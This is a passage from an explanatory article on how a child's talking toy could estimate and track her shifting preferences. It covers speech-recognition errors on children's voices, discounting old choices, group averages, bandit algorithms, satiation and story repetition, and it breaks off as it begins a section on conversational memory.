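A child gives up nothing by saying "I love dinosaurs", and she may be repeating the toy's last word or testing how it responds. Her statement is enough reason to offer dinosaurs next, but not to store a lasting fact about her.

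Unprompted requests on separate days are probably the best evidence of an interest that a toy can collect, because nobody has influenced the child's choice by ordering the options or leaving one out. But a child can only ask for things she knows the toy can do, so a lack of requests shows very little. If she asks five times in ten minutes, she may only be repeating herself because the toy misheard her.

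Parents can describe a child's preferences before the child has made any choices. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* reports that direct assessments identify what a child will work for more reliably than caregivers' suggestions alone. But parents' ratings do contain some information. Madhavan and Mani found that children whose parents rated them as more interested in a category at 18 months knew more words in it at 24 months. The parents also supplied the word counts, so the link may partly reflect their consistent opinion of the child. A designer can ask parents for a shortlist and let the child's choices rank it.

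### What the microphone gets wrong

All of this assumes that the toy hears the child correctly. Leading speech recognisers have word error rates of 40% to 80% on children's speech, compared with under 10% for the best systems on adult speech. These figures come from *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz's account of a 2026 competition to build better recognisers. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. One system turned "firetruck" into "why do not you wear", an error rate of 500%.

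The competition greatly reduced error rates, but the resulting open model still gets nearly one word in three wrong for children of Bea's age. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* gives the model's error rates as 31% at ages three and four, 11% at five to seven, 10% at eight to 11, and 5% from 12 up.

The accuracy of speech recognition depends on recording conditions as well as age. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports an error rate of 18% for three- to five-year-olds and 12% for adults in preschool classrooms, but the teachers and children wore microphones. With toddlers recorded at home, a recogniser had an error rate of 60% on individual speech sounds. Newer general-purpose models still make many errors. In *PEDBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 75% of the sounds in children's speech right, and the best system tested got 78%.

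A child's answer is easier to recognize when the toy has just asked "dinosaurs or a song?", because the toy only needs to tell two answers apart. But if it swaps the two answers 15% of the time, Bea's 70% preference for dinosaurs looks like 64%, and the number of choices needed rises from 15 to more than 30.

*Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) warns that speech recognisers might replace rare words with common ones when the sound is poor. A child with a serious interest in dinosaurs uses many rare words, so a toy may underestimate the interests that matter most to her.

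### Whose voice, and whose silence

*BabAR* (2026) found that standard recognisers readily transcribe nearby adults' speech as if it were the child's, and when two people talk at once, a recogniser often transcribes only the louder one. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) describes a system that transcribes speech and labels each speaker as a child or an adult. This would keep Bea's father's speech out of her record, but not her brother's, because the system would label both siblings as "child".

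Suppose Bea's brother picks dinosaurs only 20% of the time and makes a quarter of the choices. Dinosaurs then win 57.5% of the combined choices, and the toy needs well over 100 choices to identify Bea's favourite. If he makes half the choices, dinosaurs win only 45%, and more data will strengthen the wrong conclusion. Two children with steady tastes can also look like one child who keeps changing her mind. Asking who is playing would prevent much of this confusion.

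Silence causes a different error. In the transcripts that Sumner and colleagues studied, children gave one of the two answers to only 58% of their parents' either/or questions. The rest of the time they said nothing or something irrelevant. Speech recognisers add apparent silences by missing replies. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) found that models trained on adult speech often fail to recognise children's speech as speech.

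Many products would sensibly start a story if nobody answers, but recording that story as the child's choice can misrepresent what she prefers. Suppose a child prefers songs and picks them over dinosaur stories in 70% of her answers, but answers only 58% of the time, the same rate as the children in the transcripts, who were two and a half on average. If the toy plays a dinosaur story whenever it hears no answer and counts it as her choice, its record will show her choosing dinosaur stories 59% of the time.

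Researchers avoid this by treating silence as missing data. Nighbor and colleagues offered the puppets again if an infant did not reach for one within 10 seconds, and Melanson left out children who did not choose within 30 seconds. When a child doesn't answer, a toy can play its default story without changing its record of her preferences, even if the story plays to the end, because she may have left the room.

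## Deciding how much of a child's history to use

A toy that has recorded only the choices Bea really made still has to decide how many of them to use. Choice noise largely cancels out over many sessions, because one tired evening counts for little among thirty others. But a long record also includes things she has stopped liking. A short record is more up to date but much noisier. The best length depends on how noisy a child's choices are and how fast her preferences change. If her preferences change very fast, the toy may do better to rely mainly on what other children like.

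### Four ways to treat old choices

Suppose Bea chose dinosaurs in six of her nine sessions before the bin lorry came, and in none of the three sessions after it.

A *sliding window* gives equal weight to the last few sessions and ignores everything older. The toy estimates that Bea wants dinosaurs half the time if the window is 12 sessions, but never if it is three. The estimate can also jump just because a session from a month ago has dropped out of the window.

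*Gradual discounting* avoids these jumps. After each session the toy multiplies its old estimate by, say, 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the new result. The latest session then has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. If the toy's estimate for dinosaurs was two-thirds when the lorry arrived, three sessions without dinosaurs lower it to about one-third.

With *change detection*, the toy uses its whole record until recent choices look too different from earlier ones, then discards the old part and starts again. It might restart after three sessions in a row without dinosaurs. If Bea still wanted dinosaurs two-thirds of the time, the chance of her choosing none in any given three sessions would be one in 27. But the toy checks after every session, so it would raise a false alarm once every 39 sessions on average, or about every three months at three sessions a week.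 Waiting for five sessions in a row would reduce false alarms to less than one every two years on average, but the toy would then miss any craze that lasted only a week. Satiation can also trigger a restart, so three refusals straight after a week full of dinosaurs are weaker evidence of a changed preference than three refusals spread over a month.

None of these methods can represent a child who likes dinosaurs in general but doesn't want them this week. To do that, a model needs a stable part and a part that changes. *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts* (Zafari, Moser and Baarslag, 2018) credits Yehuda Koren with first building drifting preferences into the standard kind of recommender model, which describes users and items by a set of hidden traits.

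*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes a model that predicts a film rating by adding up several parts. If the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe gives 0.3 less than average, the starting prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The model then adjusts this for how well the film suits Joe's tastes. Koren let Joe's strictness, the film's reputation and Joe's tastes all vary over time, and fitted the model to the whole history to separate lasting patterns from passing ones.

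A similar model for Bea would have a slowly changing score for dinosaurs and a temporary adjustment for this week. Three refusals would mostly change the adjustment, and dinosaurs would return to her list as it faded. But Koren had over 100 million ratings from about half a million Netflix customers, or roughly 200 each. One child would give a toy too little data to estimate how quickly such adjustments usually fade, so it would have to learn this from many children.

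Other users' data also helps detect changes that have nothing to do with taste. In early 2004 the average Netflix rating suddenly rose from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Judged from one customer's ratings alone, the rise would have looked as if that customer had started to enjoy films more. Likewise, if a software update changes how a toy words its questions, hundreds of children may seem to change their minds on the same day.

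### The best window for one topic

A simple model shows how long a sliding window should be. In each session, the toy gets one reading of how much Bea likes dinosaurs. The reading equals her true liking plus noise with variance *r*, meaning that the noise's squared size averages *r*. Between sessions, her true liking moves up or down by a random amount with variance *q*. The toy averages its last *n* readings to estimate her current liking, and the error is the average squared difference between that estimate and her true liking.

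Noise contributes *r*/*n* to the error, so it shrinks as the window grows. The rest of the error comes from old readings. Bea's latest step is missing from all but one of the *n* readings, the step before it is missing from all but two, and so on. The steps are independent, so their contributions add up to *q*[(*n* − 1)² + (*n* − 2)² + … + 1²]/*n*². The sum of squares has a standard formula, which gives:

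error = *r*/*n* + *q*(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/(6*n*)

Suppose that *r* is 1. For a slow-changing child with a *q* of 0.03, liking takes about 33 sessions, or 11 weeks, to change by as much as the noise in a single session. For a fast-changing child with a *q* of 0.75, this takes a session or two.

| Sessions in the window | Error for the slow-changing child | Error for the fast-changing child |
|---|---|---|
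| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.51 | **0.69** |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 10 | **0.19** | 2.24 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 4.68 |

The best window is 10 sessions for the slow-changing child and two for the fast-changing one. For the slow-changing child, five to 20 sessions work nearly as well. For the fast-changing child, a 10-session window produces more than twice the error of using the last session alone. A designer who doesn't know which kind of child is playing should therefore choose a short window. Three sessions is a reasonable compromise, with an error of 0.35 for the slow-changing child and 0.75 for the fast-changing one.

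For other values, the best window is close to the square root of 3*r*/*q*, so it doubles if a child's choices become four times as noisy and halves if her liking drifts four times as fast. Gradual discounting does slightly better than any window in this model. The best discount rate gives the latest session a weight of 16% for the slow-changing child and 57% for the fast-changing one, with errors of 0.16 and 0.57.

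To use the formula, a designer has to estimate *r* and *q*. The monthly rankings from four people with developmental disabilities offer a rough example. If each month's ranking is treated as one reading, the best window is about two months for leisure items, four for food and six for social attention, which suggests that one product may need several windows. Similarly, Zafari and colleagues found in much larger sets of ratings that the kind of product heavily affects which parts of a preference change and how.

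### Tests on real histories

Koren tried discounting customers' older ratings at many different rates on the Netflix data. Predictions grew more accurate as the discounting got weaker and were most accurate with none, even though customers' tastes changed over the years.

Old ratings can still be useful because many preferences last and because one person's ratings can improve other people's recommendations. Suppose Bea liked both dinosaurs and volcanoes in March. By June this may be a poor guide to what Bea wants, but it is still evidence that children who like one tend to like the other. A company can use old choices to learn which topics go together and only recent ones to estimate what Bea likes now. But it would have to keep the old choices, and many parents want a toy to save nothing.

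Discounting older choices at a different rate for each person seems to help only a little, if at all. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) simulated four and a half years of listening by 1,262 people who were 12 to 25 at the start, and compared it with what they actually listened to. It tested six settings, ranging from favouring the genres a person played most often to favouring those played most recently. Each setting was the best one for at least a tenth of the listeners. But with one recommender, choosing the best setting for each person gave an average match of 0.625, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.624 for using the best single setting for everyone. With another recommender, it did slightly worse than the best single setting.

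The personal settings also went out of date. For listeners who were 13 at the start, the match fell from 0.68 in the first month to 0.58 a year later and 0.50 by age 17. Alternative music stayed at about a fifth of the artists the simulation chose for them, while its real share fell from 17% to 13%. Younger listeners moved further from their original tastes than older ones, although the simulation lost accuracy at a similar rate for all ages. These listeners were much older than Bea, but a toy has far less data on each child than a music service has on each teenager. Estimating a separate rate of change for each child is probably not worth the trouble at first.

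Newer systems try to predict how a user's tastes will change. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, divided the histories of about 99,000 Amazon shoppers into months and used a language model to turn each month into a numerical summary. The system combines a shopper's current tastes, the direction of recent change, and a prediction of the next month. MEMOIR effectively tied with the best existing system, 0.0643 to 0.0641, on a score for how high each system ranked the item the shopper chose.

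Removing the step that divides the history into months lowered the score by only 1.6%. Limiting the history to three, six or 12 months gave results identical to four decimal places. The average shopper had nearly six months of activity, so the three-month limit should have changed the results. The setting may not have worked as intended.

MEMOIR ranked items better than its rival for the shoppers whose purchases changed the most or the least, but worse for the half in between. Bae suggests that shoppers in the middle may go back and forth between categories, while the system predicts that change will continue in one direction, but he has not tested this. If he is right, such a system would suit Bea badly, because she dropped dinosaurs and asked for them again a week later.

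Shopping data also makes tastes seem to change faster than they do. Ninety-two per cent of the items in a typical month were new to the shopper, which Bae takes as a sign of changing preferences. But someone who buys headphones in May doesn't need another pair in June, whereas a child who likes a story often wants to hear it again the next day.

### Combining a child's history with the group average

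A toy can also guess that Bea likes whatever children her age usually like. If children's liking for dinosaurs varies around the average for their age with a variance of 0.5, guessing that average for every child gives an error of 0.5. For the slow-changing child, this is much worse than using the last ten sessions, which gives 0.19. But for the fast-changing child, it is better than using only the child's own choices, which gives 0.69 with the last two sessions and 0.57 with the best gradual discounting.

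The toy does better still by combining the child's own history with the group average. If it gives weight *w* to the history, which has error *E*, and weight 1 − *w* to the group average, which has error 0.5, the combined error is *w*²*E* + (1 − *w*)² × 0.5, as long as the two errors are unrelated. This is smallest when *w* = 0.5/(0.5 + *E*).

| | Error from own history | Error from group average | Best weight on own history | Error after combining |
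|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-changing child | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Fast-changing child | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

For both children, the combined estimate has a smaller error than either of its parts. The same formula also gives the weight for a new child's history. After a single session, the error from her own history is 1, so the toy should give that session a weight of one-third, however fast she changes. For the slow-changing child, the weight on her history rises to a half after two sessions and to nearly three-quarters after ten.

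These figures depend on two approximations. The first is that a child's liking follows a random walk, with nothing pulling it back towards a usual level. If that were true, the variance between fast-changing children would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 after one session and keep rising. The second is that the errors are independent. A child who likes dinosaurs unusually much today probably liked them less last week, so her own history and the group average will both tend to underestimate how much she likes them now. Satiation also correlates the noise in neighbouring sessions, which makes averaging less effective. A real change may also be a sudden jump, like Bea's when the lorry came.

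A more realistic version of the model pulls each child back towards the group average just enough to keep the variance between children at 0.5. With the same windows, the best weight on the child's own history becomes 0.79 for the slow-changing child, with an error of 0.15, and 0.38 for the fast-changing child, with an error of 0.38. Combining the child's own history with the group average is still better than using either alone.

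All the errors so far are for the child's liking in the latest session. Predicting it for the next session is harder, because it will have changed again by then. The best weight on the slow-changing child's history falls only slightly, to 0.77. For the fast-changing child it falls to about 0.1, and combining her history with the group average gives an error of 0.49, almost the same as using the group average alone. Her choices today can help the toy pick her next story today, but they are almost no help in planning Friday's session, when the toy will have to offer her a few different things and see what she takes.

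### Do good averages for children exist?

Large public datasets contain almost nothing about children of Bea's age. *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (Schedl and Bauer, 2017) studied about 6,000 users of the music site Last.fm who gave their age as 6 to 18, but only about 80 of them were 12 or younger. *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) excluded listeners under 12 to allow for age limits on social media. *Can we leverage rating patterns from traditional users to enhance recommendations* (Madrazo Azpiazu, Green and colleagues, 2018) attributes the shortage of ratings by children to privacy rules. Those rules protect children, but they also leave designers to guess what an average four-year-old likes.

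Schedl and Bauer predicted how often each user would play each artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The typical error was 29.1 when they used listeners of all ages, 7.8 when they used only those up to 18, and 5.2 when they used only those aged 6 to 12. They concluded that young people benefit from recommendations based on their peers. But children's play counts may simply be easier to predict. The 29.1 is an average that includes adults, whose error was 77.5 when modelled separately, and Schedl and Bauer did not report how well the all-ages model predicted the children.

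A fairer test is to give the same children recommendations from both kinds of data. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) did this for films, books and music. Its "children" were mostly teenagers, aged 12 to 16 or 17 depending on the dataset, and made up 4% to 8% of users. The scores below are for one of the paper's personalised methods and measure how near the top of the list it put items the user chose. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

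| | Children, method trained on all ages | Adults of the main age group, method trained on all ages | Children, method trained on children only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.197 |
| Books | 0.106 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| Music | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.033 |

When the data came mostly from adults, children got worse film recommendations than adults did. Children's book recommendations scored higher than adults', but the difference was not statistically significant, and the recommended genres matched past reading less well for children than for adults. Children got better music recommendations than adults, probably because the children mostly played songs that were popular with everyone, and played them repeatedly.

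Removing the adults from the data made the personalised recommendations worse in all three areas, possibly because the children-only sets were so small, with just 218 film viewers and 266 readers. But for a list of the most popular films, the score for children rose from 0.129 to 0.152 when Ungruh and colleagues counted only what other children watched. Such a list is the simplest kind of group average, and it seems to need much less data than a personalised method.

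Adding adults' data can also make predictions of children's preferences less accurate. Madrazo Azpiazu and colleagues used ratings from Dogo Movies, a site where children review children's films. When they added a million ratings from a general film site, the typical error in predicting the children's ratings rose from 0.82 to 0.88 stars with the best method, and from 0.86 to 1.31 with another. Including only adults who had rated at least two children's films helped slightly, but the predictions were still worse than with no adult ratings. The children nearly always gave four or five stars, while adults used the whole scale. An adult may give three stars to a film they thought was fine, which children on the site rarely did.

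The evidence closest to Bea's age comes from a library of learning apps for children aged 2 to 10 and their families. In *Data-Driven Interaction Review of an Ed-Tech Application* (2018), recommending the most popular apps led to more engagement than two other methods, and collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on similar users, added nothing. This was one company's version of collaborative filtering, and a better one might have helped. Children also clicked more on apps at the left of the row. An app can therefore become popular because of where the designer put it, and a group average of those clicks will reflect that placement.

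A toy company doesn't need millions of users to collect a usable average. With the variances used above, one session from each of 30 children of the same age would estimate the average liking for dinosaurs with an error of 1.5/30, or 0.05. Using that estimate for a new child would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.55. The company would have to vary the order of the options, recruit families like those who will use the toy, and repeat the sessions as fashions change. Even then, the average would only describe what children choose. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Is Not Enough*, found that standard tests of recommenders don't show whether the recommended content suits children's maturity.

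### Averages by age and gender

A narrower group should resemble the child more closely but contains fewer children. Age is usually worth including when defining the group. In the book data that Ungruh and colleagues studied, 16-year-olds' genre choices were closer to adults' than to 12-year-olds'. Preferences probably differ at least as much between ages four and eight, because most children learn to read in between.

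The case for using gender is weaker. Among the young listeners Schedl and Bauer studied, metal made up 7.2% of boys' listening and 4.4% of girls', while pop made up 11.7% of boys' and 14.7% of girls'. These gaps are small compared with the differences among boys and among girls. Knowing a listener's gender would reduce the variance in how much metal they played by only about 2%, and in how much pop by about 6%. In the example above, a 6% reduction would lower the variance between children from 0.5 to 0.47, which would hardly improve the toy's guesses.

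Some gender gaps are larger in younger children. The Midwestern parents reported science interests about three times as often for four-year-old boys as for girls, but even there gender accounts for only about a tenth of the variation from one interview to the next.

A toy that uses such an average will offer dinosaurs to girls less often, so girls will have fewer chances to choose them and the next average will show a wider gap. The stereotypes children observe can also influence their later beliefs and behaviour (Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera, 2025, *Mirror, Mirror*). The problem is worst for young children whose tastes change quickly, because a toy that follows the formula will rely most on the group average for them. A designer can avoid most of this problem by using one average for all children of the same age. For a girl like Bea, that average would include the boys who love dinosaurs,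 and the toy would be more likely to suggest a stegosaurus.

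## Choosing what to offer when today's favourite cannot be predicted

A toy has to offer Bea a topic on Friday even when it can barely predict what she will want. It can offer the topic with the best record so far, or try another to find out whether she likes it. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives a little information about one machine and none about the others.

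Offering something new can make today's session worse in exchange for a chance of better ones later. Suppose dinosaur stories please Bea 70% of the time, and the toy has never offered volcanoes. There is a one-in-four chance that volcano stories would please her 90% of the time, and otherwise they would please her only 40% of the time. The average is 52.5%, so each trial lowers the expected chance of pleasing her by 17.5 percentage points. If she does prefer volcanoes, every later session improves by 20 points, but the chance of that is one in four, so the expected gain is only 5 points per later session. Bea's tastes have to stay the same for four more sessions to make up for one trial. If it takes five stories to find out, they have to stay the same for about 18 sessions, or six weeks at three sessions a week.

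### Thompson sampling and the two coins

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that some recommender systems use, decides when to experiment:

1. For each topic, work out which success rates are plausible given the record so far.
2. Pick one of those plausible rates at random for each topic.
3. Offer the topic with the highest rate picked.
4. Record what the child did, and repeat.

Suppose Bea has accepted dinosaurs in six of nine sessions, and the toy started with no opinion about either topic. The plausible rates for dinosaurs cluster around 64%, while for volcanoes any rate is equally plausible. Volcanoes therefore get the higher rate, and the toy offers them, about 36% of the time. If Bea refuses them three times, that share falls to about 3.5%. This works well when tastes are stable, because the toy soon stops trying topics she dislikes.

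It can work badly when tastes change. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives the example of a player who tosses one of two coins each turn and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half never do. Each turn, there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. The player knows these rules but can't see the replacements.

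One toss of the second coin shows which kind it is, but by the next turn that information is almost certainly useless. Even straight after a win, the second coin has only a 50.5% chance of paying again. The best strategy is never to toss it, which earns 99 cents a turn. Thompson sampling always picks a rate of 99% for the first coin, and picks either 0% or 100% for the second, each about half the time. When it picks 100%, the player tosses the second coin. Those tosses pay about 50 cents on average, so the player earns at most 75 cents a turn overall. The player never learns to stop tossing the second coin, because there is always a new one to test.

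A shorter window wouldn't solve this. Liu and colleagues point out that versions of Thompson sampling with sliding windows, discounting or change detection still toss the second coin some of the time. These methods are designed to better estimate what each coin pays now, but they don't account for how long a test result will stay useful.

### What is worth learning about a child

Information durability is how long something learned about a preference stays useful for predicting later choices. It is very low for the second coin. Liu and colleagues instead propose predictive sampling, which accounts for durability by picking a plausible future for each option at random and calculating what that future would imply about the option's value today. It then chooses the option with the highest result.

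If an option rarely changes, its future reveals a lot about its present, so its calculated value varies widely from one draw to the next. An option the system knows little about will therefore sometimes have the highest value and be tried. The calculated value of a constantly changing option stays near the average, because its future reveals almost nothing about today. The second coin's calculated chance of heads never exceeds about 51%, compared with 99% for the first coin, so the player doesn't choose it.

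In simulations, predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment that Liu and colleagues tried. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version for large recommender systems, which outperformed the leading alternatives on two real recommendation datasets, one covering a week and the other two months. One child makes far too few choices to train such a system, but a designer can apply the principle without the algorithm.

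Bea's need for short sentences will probably last for months, and it affects everything the toy says to her. Her dislike of loud noises is also likely to last, and ignoring it could upset her. The toy should learn both early. Her favourite colour today affects one picture and may be different on Friday. If a drawing game needs a colour, the toy should ask for one and not store the answer.

Mistakes about lasting traits also do the most damage. A toy that wrongly decides Bea needs short sentences could talk down to her for months, so it should occasionally try a longer one.

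### Resting a favourite

Predictive sampling assumes that preferences change at their own pace, whatever the system offers. Satiation breaks this assumption, because offering dinosaurs is what makes Bea tired of them. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model it with two equations:

enjoyment today = base enjoyment − *λ* × satiation today

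satiation next time = *γ* × (satiation today + 1 if the system offers the item today)

The number *λ* sets how strongly satiation reduces enjoyment, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that remains by the next session. The full model adds random variation to satiation.

Suppose Bea's base enjoyment of dinosaurs is 10 points, *λ* is 4 and *γ* is 0.5. Songs are always worth 6 points to her because she never tires of them.

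| Schedule | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Session 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs every time | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 43.9 |
| Dinosaurs and songs in turn | 10 | 6 (song) | 9 | 6 (song) | 8.8 | 6 (song) | 45.8 |
| Dinosaurs twice, then songs and dinosaurs in turn | 10 | 8 | 6 (song) | 8.5 | 6 (song) | 8.6 | 47.1 |

The last schedule ties for the best possible total over six sessions. A toy that always chose whatever Bea would enjoy most that day would never follow it, because she enjoys dinosaur stories more than songs every day, even when she is tired of dinosaurs. Playing a song raises the total because she enjoys the next dinosaur story so much more. But this depends on having a decent alternative. If songs were worth only 3 points, choosing dinosaurs every time would be best.

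Liu and colleagues also proved that when all the options are equally enjoyable and satiation works the same way for each, the best strategy is to choose the most appealing option each time, which amounts to rotating through them. A designer who knows nothing about how a child's favourites differ can therefore rotate them.

Bea's base enjoyment of dinosaurs stays at 10 throughout, so the toy should pause a favourite she has tired of, not delete it. After six dinosaur sessions in a row, three sessions without dinosaurs would bring her enjoyment back up to 9.5.

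The algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose for estimating *λ* and *γ* starts by offering each item repeatedly, so a toy using it would have to bore Bea with dinosaurs to measure how quickly she tires of them. The toy also can't observe her enjoyment directly. A standard rest of a few sessions for every child is more practical, as long as the child can end it by asking for the topic.

### Asking, menus, following and silence

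Bandit methods assume that the only way to learn about an option is to try it, but Bea can often say what she wants. On the first Wednesday, asking her "Dinosaurs or a song?" would have taken a few seconds and probably spared her the start of a stegosaurus story she didn't want.

A small menu also makes a poor prediction more useful. Suppose that in the fourth week the toy estimates a 50% chance that Bea most wants bin lorries, 25% for dinosaurs, 15% for a song and 10% for something else. If it starts talking about lorries, it will be right half the time. If it offers lorries and dinosaurs, her favourite will be on the menu 75% of the time, and adding a song raises that to 90%. A fourth option can add at most 10 percentage points, and Bea would have to remember a longer list. The menu also keeps dinosaurs available, and if Bea has lost interest in them, she can choose something else without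 sitting through a dinosaur story first.

If a child's favourite today is equally likely to be any of eight topics, a toy that offers three of them will include it only 37.5% of the time, so it should ask an open question such as "What shall we do?" It can also follow her lead by responding to whatever she brings up. This produces unprompted requests, which are the best evidence of an interest. When she is already busy with a game, the toy can stay silent, since any offer would interrupt her.

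### How many options

Preschoolers like to choose from many options but may spend longer with what they pick when there are fewer. Maimaran (2017), in *To increase engagement, offer less*, showed 43 five-year-olds a set of two books and a set of seven. Most thought that choosing from the two would be easier, but 77% wanted to choose from the seven. In a second experiment, 42 children each chose a book to look at and take home. Those who chose from two looked at their book for 132 seconds on average, compared with 96 seconds for those who chose from seven. In a third experiment, with 59 children, those who chose from two building games played for about eight minutes, while those who chose from six played for just under four.

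Maimaran suggests that a large set makes choosing harder and leaves children thinking about what they gave up. Choosing from it may also be so much fun that they want less play afterwards. Children offered two options played for longer, even though the pairs were random and often left out a child's favourite. This is a problem for any toy that measures liking by time spent, because a long session could be due to the small number of options rather than the child's love of the game.

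Large sets of options don't seem to put toddlers off. In *More is more* (2023), children aged about two and a half could take a sticker from a page with only one or from a page with between two and 26. They chose the fuller page 70% of the time, and no less often as the number of stickers grew. In a second experiment, with up to 53 stickers, they also chose it 70% of the time. But this is weak evidence that toddlers value choosing, because a child who took any sticker at random would pick from the fuller page about 90% of the time in the first experiment, and more often the more stickers it had. The experiments also didn't measure how satisfied the children were with their stickers.

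Schupak and Peer, in *Choice overload among children*, did measure satisfaction, in 442 children. Among the 111 preschoolers, those with average or lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were less satisfied when they chose from a larger set. First-graders showed no consistent pattern, and fourth-graders tended to be happier with more options. Their poster shows sets of three, six, 12 and 18 items, so even the smallest set had more options than Maimaran's pairs.

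For a talking toy, two or three options seem about right at Bea's age. Children in these studies could see everything on offer, but a child listening to a toy has to remember the options, so the limit for spoken menus is probably lower. A tablet could show a few more.

Most people like having a choice, though not always. Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Choice versus no choice*, reviewed 22 small experiments with participants of all ages. Of 131 people, 103 preferred to choose, eight preferred not to, and 20 had no preference. These preferences changed during most of the experiments that tracked them, for instance when choosing took more effort. Culture may matter too. *The effects of manipulating choice on children's enjoyment and performance* describes an experiment in which Anglo American schoolchildren did better on anagram puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American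 children did better when their mothers chose. A toy should therefore let a child say "you pick", and it shouldn't keep asking a child who never wants to decide.

### When an unexpected choice is exploration

Children also have to choose between familiar options and new ones, and they often try something new when a familiar option would earn them more. Gao and Sloutsky (2025), in *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner*, gave 30 four-year-olds a game with four options. The best option gave about 20 coins. Another gave about two, but showed a different cartoon animal every time. Although the screen showed in advance how many coins each option would give, the four-year-olds chose the one with the new animal 42% of the time and the one with the most coins 33% of the time. Five- and six-year-olds chose the new animal 18% of the time, and adults 7%.

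Gao and Sloutsky then hid the animals and payouts until after each choice. The four-year-olds' choices of the option with new animals fell to 21%, even though they could generally point out which option that was. They seem to have been responding more to seeing something new than to expecting it. Four-year-olds are therefore likely to tap a new picture on a tablet app's menu, whether or not they like the topic. The effect may be weaker for a toy that only speaks.

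This makes one surprising choice poor evidence of a changed preference. In the earlier calculation, each time Bea chose a topic, the odds that she preferred it were multiplied by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If a child who still prefers dinosaurs picks a new topic 42% of the time just because it is new, the multiplier is only 0.7/0.42, or 1.7. After three such choices, the odds are under 5 to 1 instead of nearly 13 to 1. Bin lorries also stop being new after a session or two, so Bea's later requests for them are better evidence of her preference than her first.

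Children also explore for reasons other than novelty. In *Development of directed and random exploration in children* (Meder, Wu and colleagues, 2021), 102 children aged four to nine searched a grid of 64 hidden tiles for rewards, with 25 taps per round. Children could tap a good tile again for about the same reward, but few did so often. When good tiles were close together, average rewards fell towards the end of a round, as children kept looking elsewhere. Random choices became much less common with age, but even the youngest children deliberately chose some tiles because they were uncertain about them.

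Deliberate exploration continues in older children. According to Meder and colleagues, a 2019 study by Schulz and colleagues found that children aged seven to 11 explored this way more than adults did, but chose no more randomly. The children also generalised less than adults from one option to similar ones. If younger children do the same, a toy shouldn't assume that a child who enjoyed one dinosaur story will expect to enjoy the next.

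Designers shouldn't try to correct this exploration. Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults, even though both expected to lose something by it, and that exploration was associated with learning. When Bea tries volcanoes for the first time, the toy should tell her the story and keep dinosaurs on its list of things she likes. If volcanoes are a new interest, she will probably ask for them again.

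### The same story again

A toy that rotates topics and rests favourites could end up avoiding the repetition that young children often want. *Goodnight book* notes that they frequently ask to hear a favourite story again, particularly at bedtime. They also learn from repetition. Horst (2013), in *Context and repetition in word learning*, describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard storybooks with made-up names for unfamiliar objects. Over three days, one group heard nine different stories, while the other heard three stories three times each. Every child heard each new word 12 times.

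Both groups did well when tested straight after the stories, though the children who had heard repeated stories remembered more. Three to six days after last hearing the words, only that group still did better than guessing. In a later version, with the repeats on different days, children recalled 60% of the words from repeated stories and 44% of those from different stories.

Horst's explanation is that a child hearing a story for the first time has to follow the plot and work out who the characters are. By the third reading, the child is familiar with both and can pay attention to details such as a new word. The results concern vocabulary, so they don't show that repetition is best for everything a toy might teach.

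Horst cites studies in which repeating videos and stories increased enjoyment, which also challenges the satiation model, where enjoyment falls from the second exposure onwards. Satiation may set in only after a child knows a story well. A child can also be tired of hearing about new dinosaurs but still want the one story she knows by heart. The toy should apply its rest rule only to its own suggestions, never to Bea's requests.

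A toy that uses a language model writes a new story each time, so if Bea asks for the stegosaurus story again, she may get different sentences and a different ending. The books in Horst's experiments had the same words and pictures every time, so the results may not apply to a reworded story. To tell Bea the same story, the toy has to save the text and read it back unchanged.

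## Keeping a conversational memory up to date

A toy's memory of what Bea likes has to change when her preferences change, even though a saved story should stay the same. Language models can often repeat what a user told them months ago, but they are much worse at detecting that it is no longer true.

### How a model gets its memories

Designers give a language model a memory of its user in three main ways. They can put the whole conversation history into the prompt, which soon becomes expensive. They can have the model keep a page of notes and rewrite it as new conversations arrive. Or they can store many short facts and retrieve only the few that seem relevant to what the user has just said.

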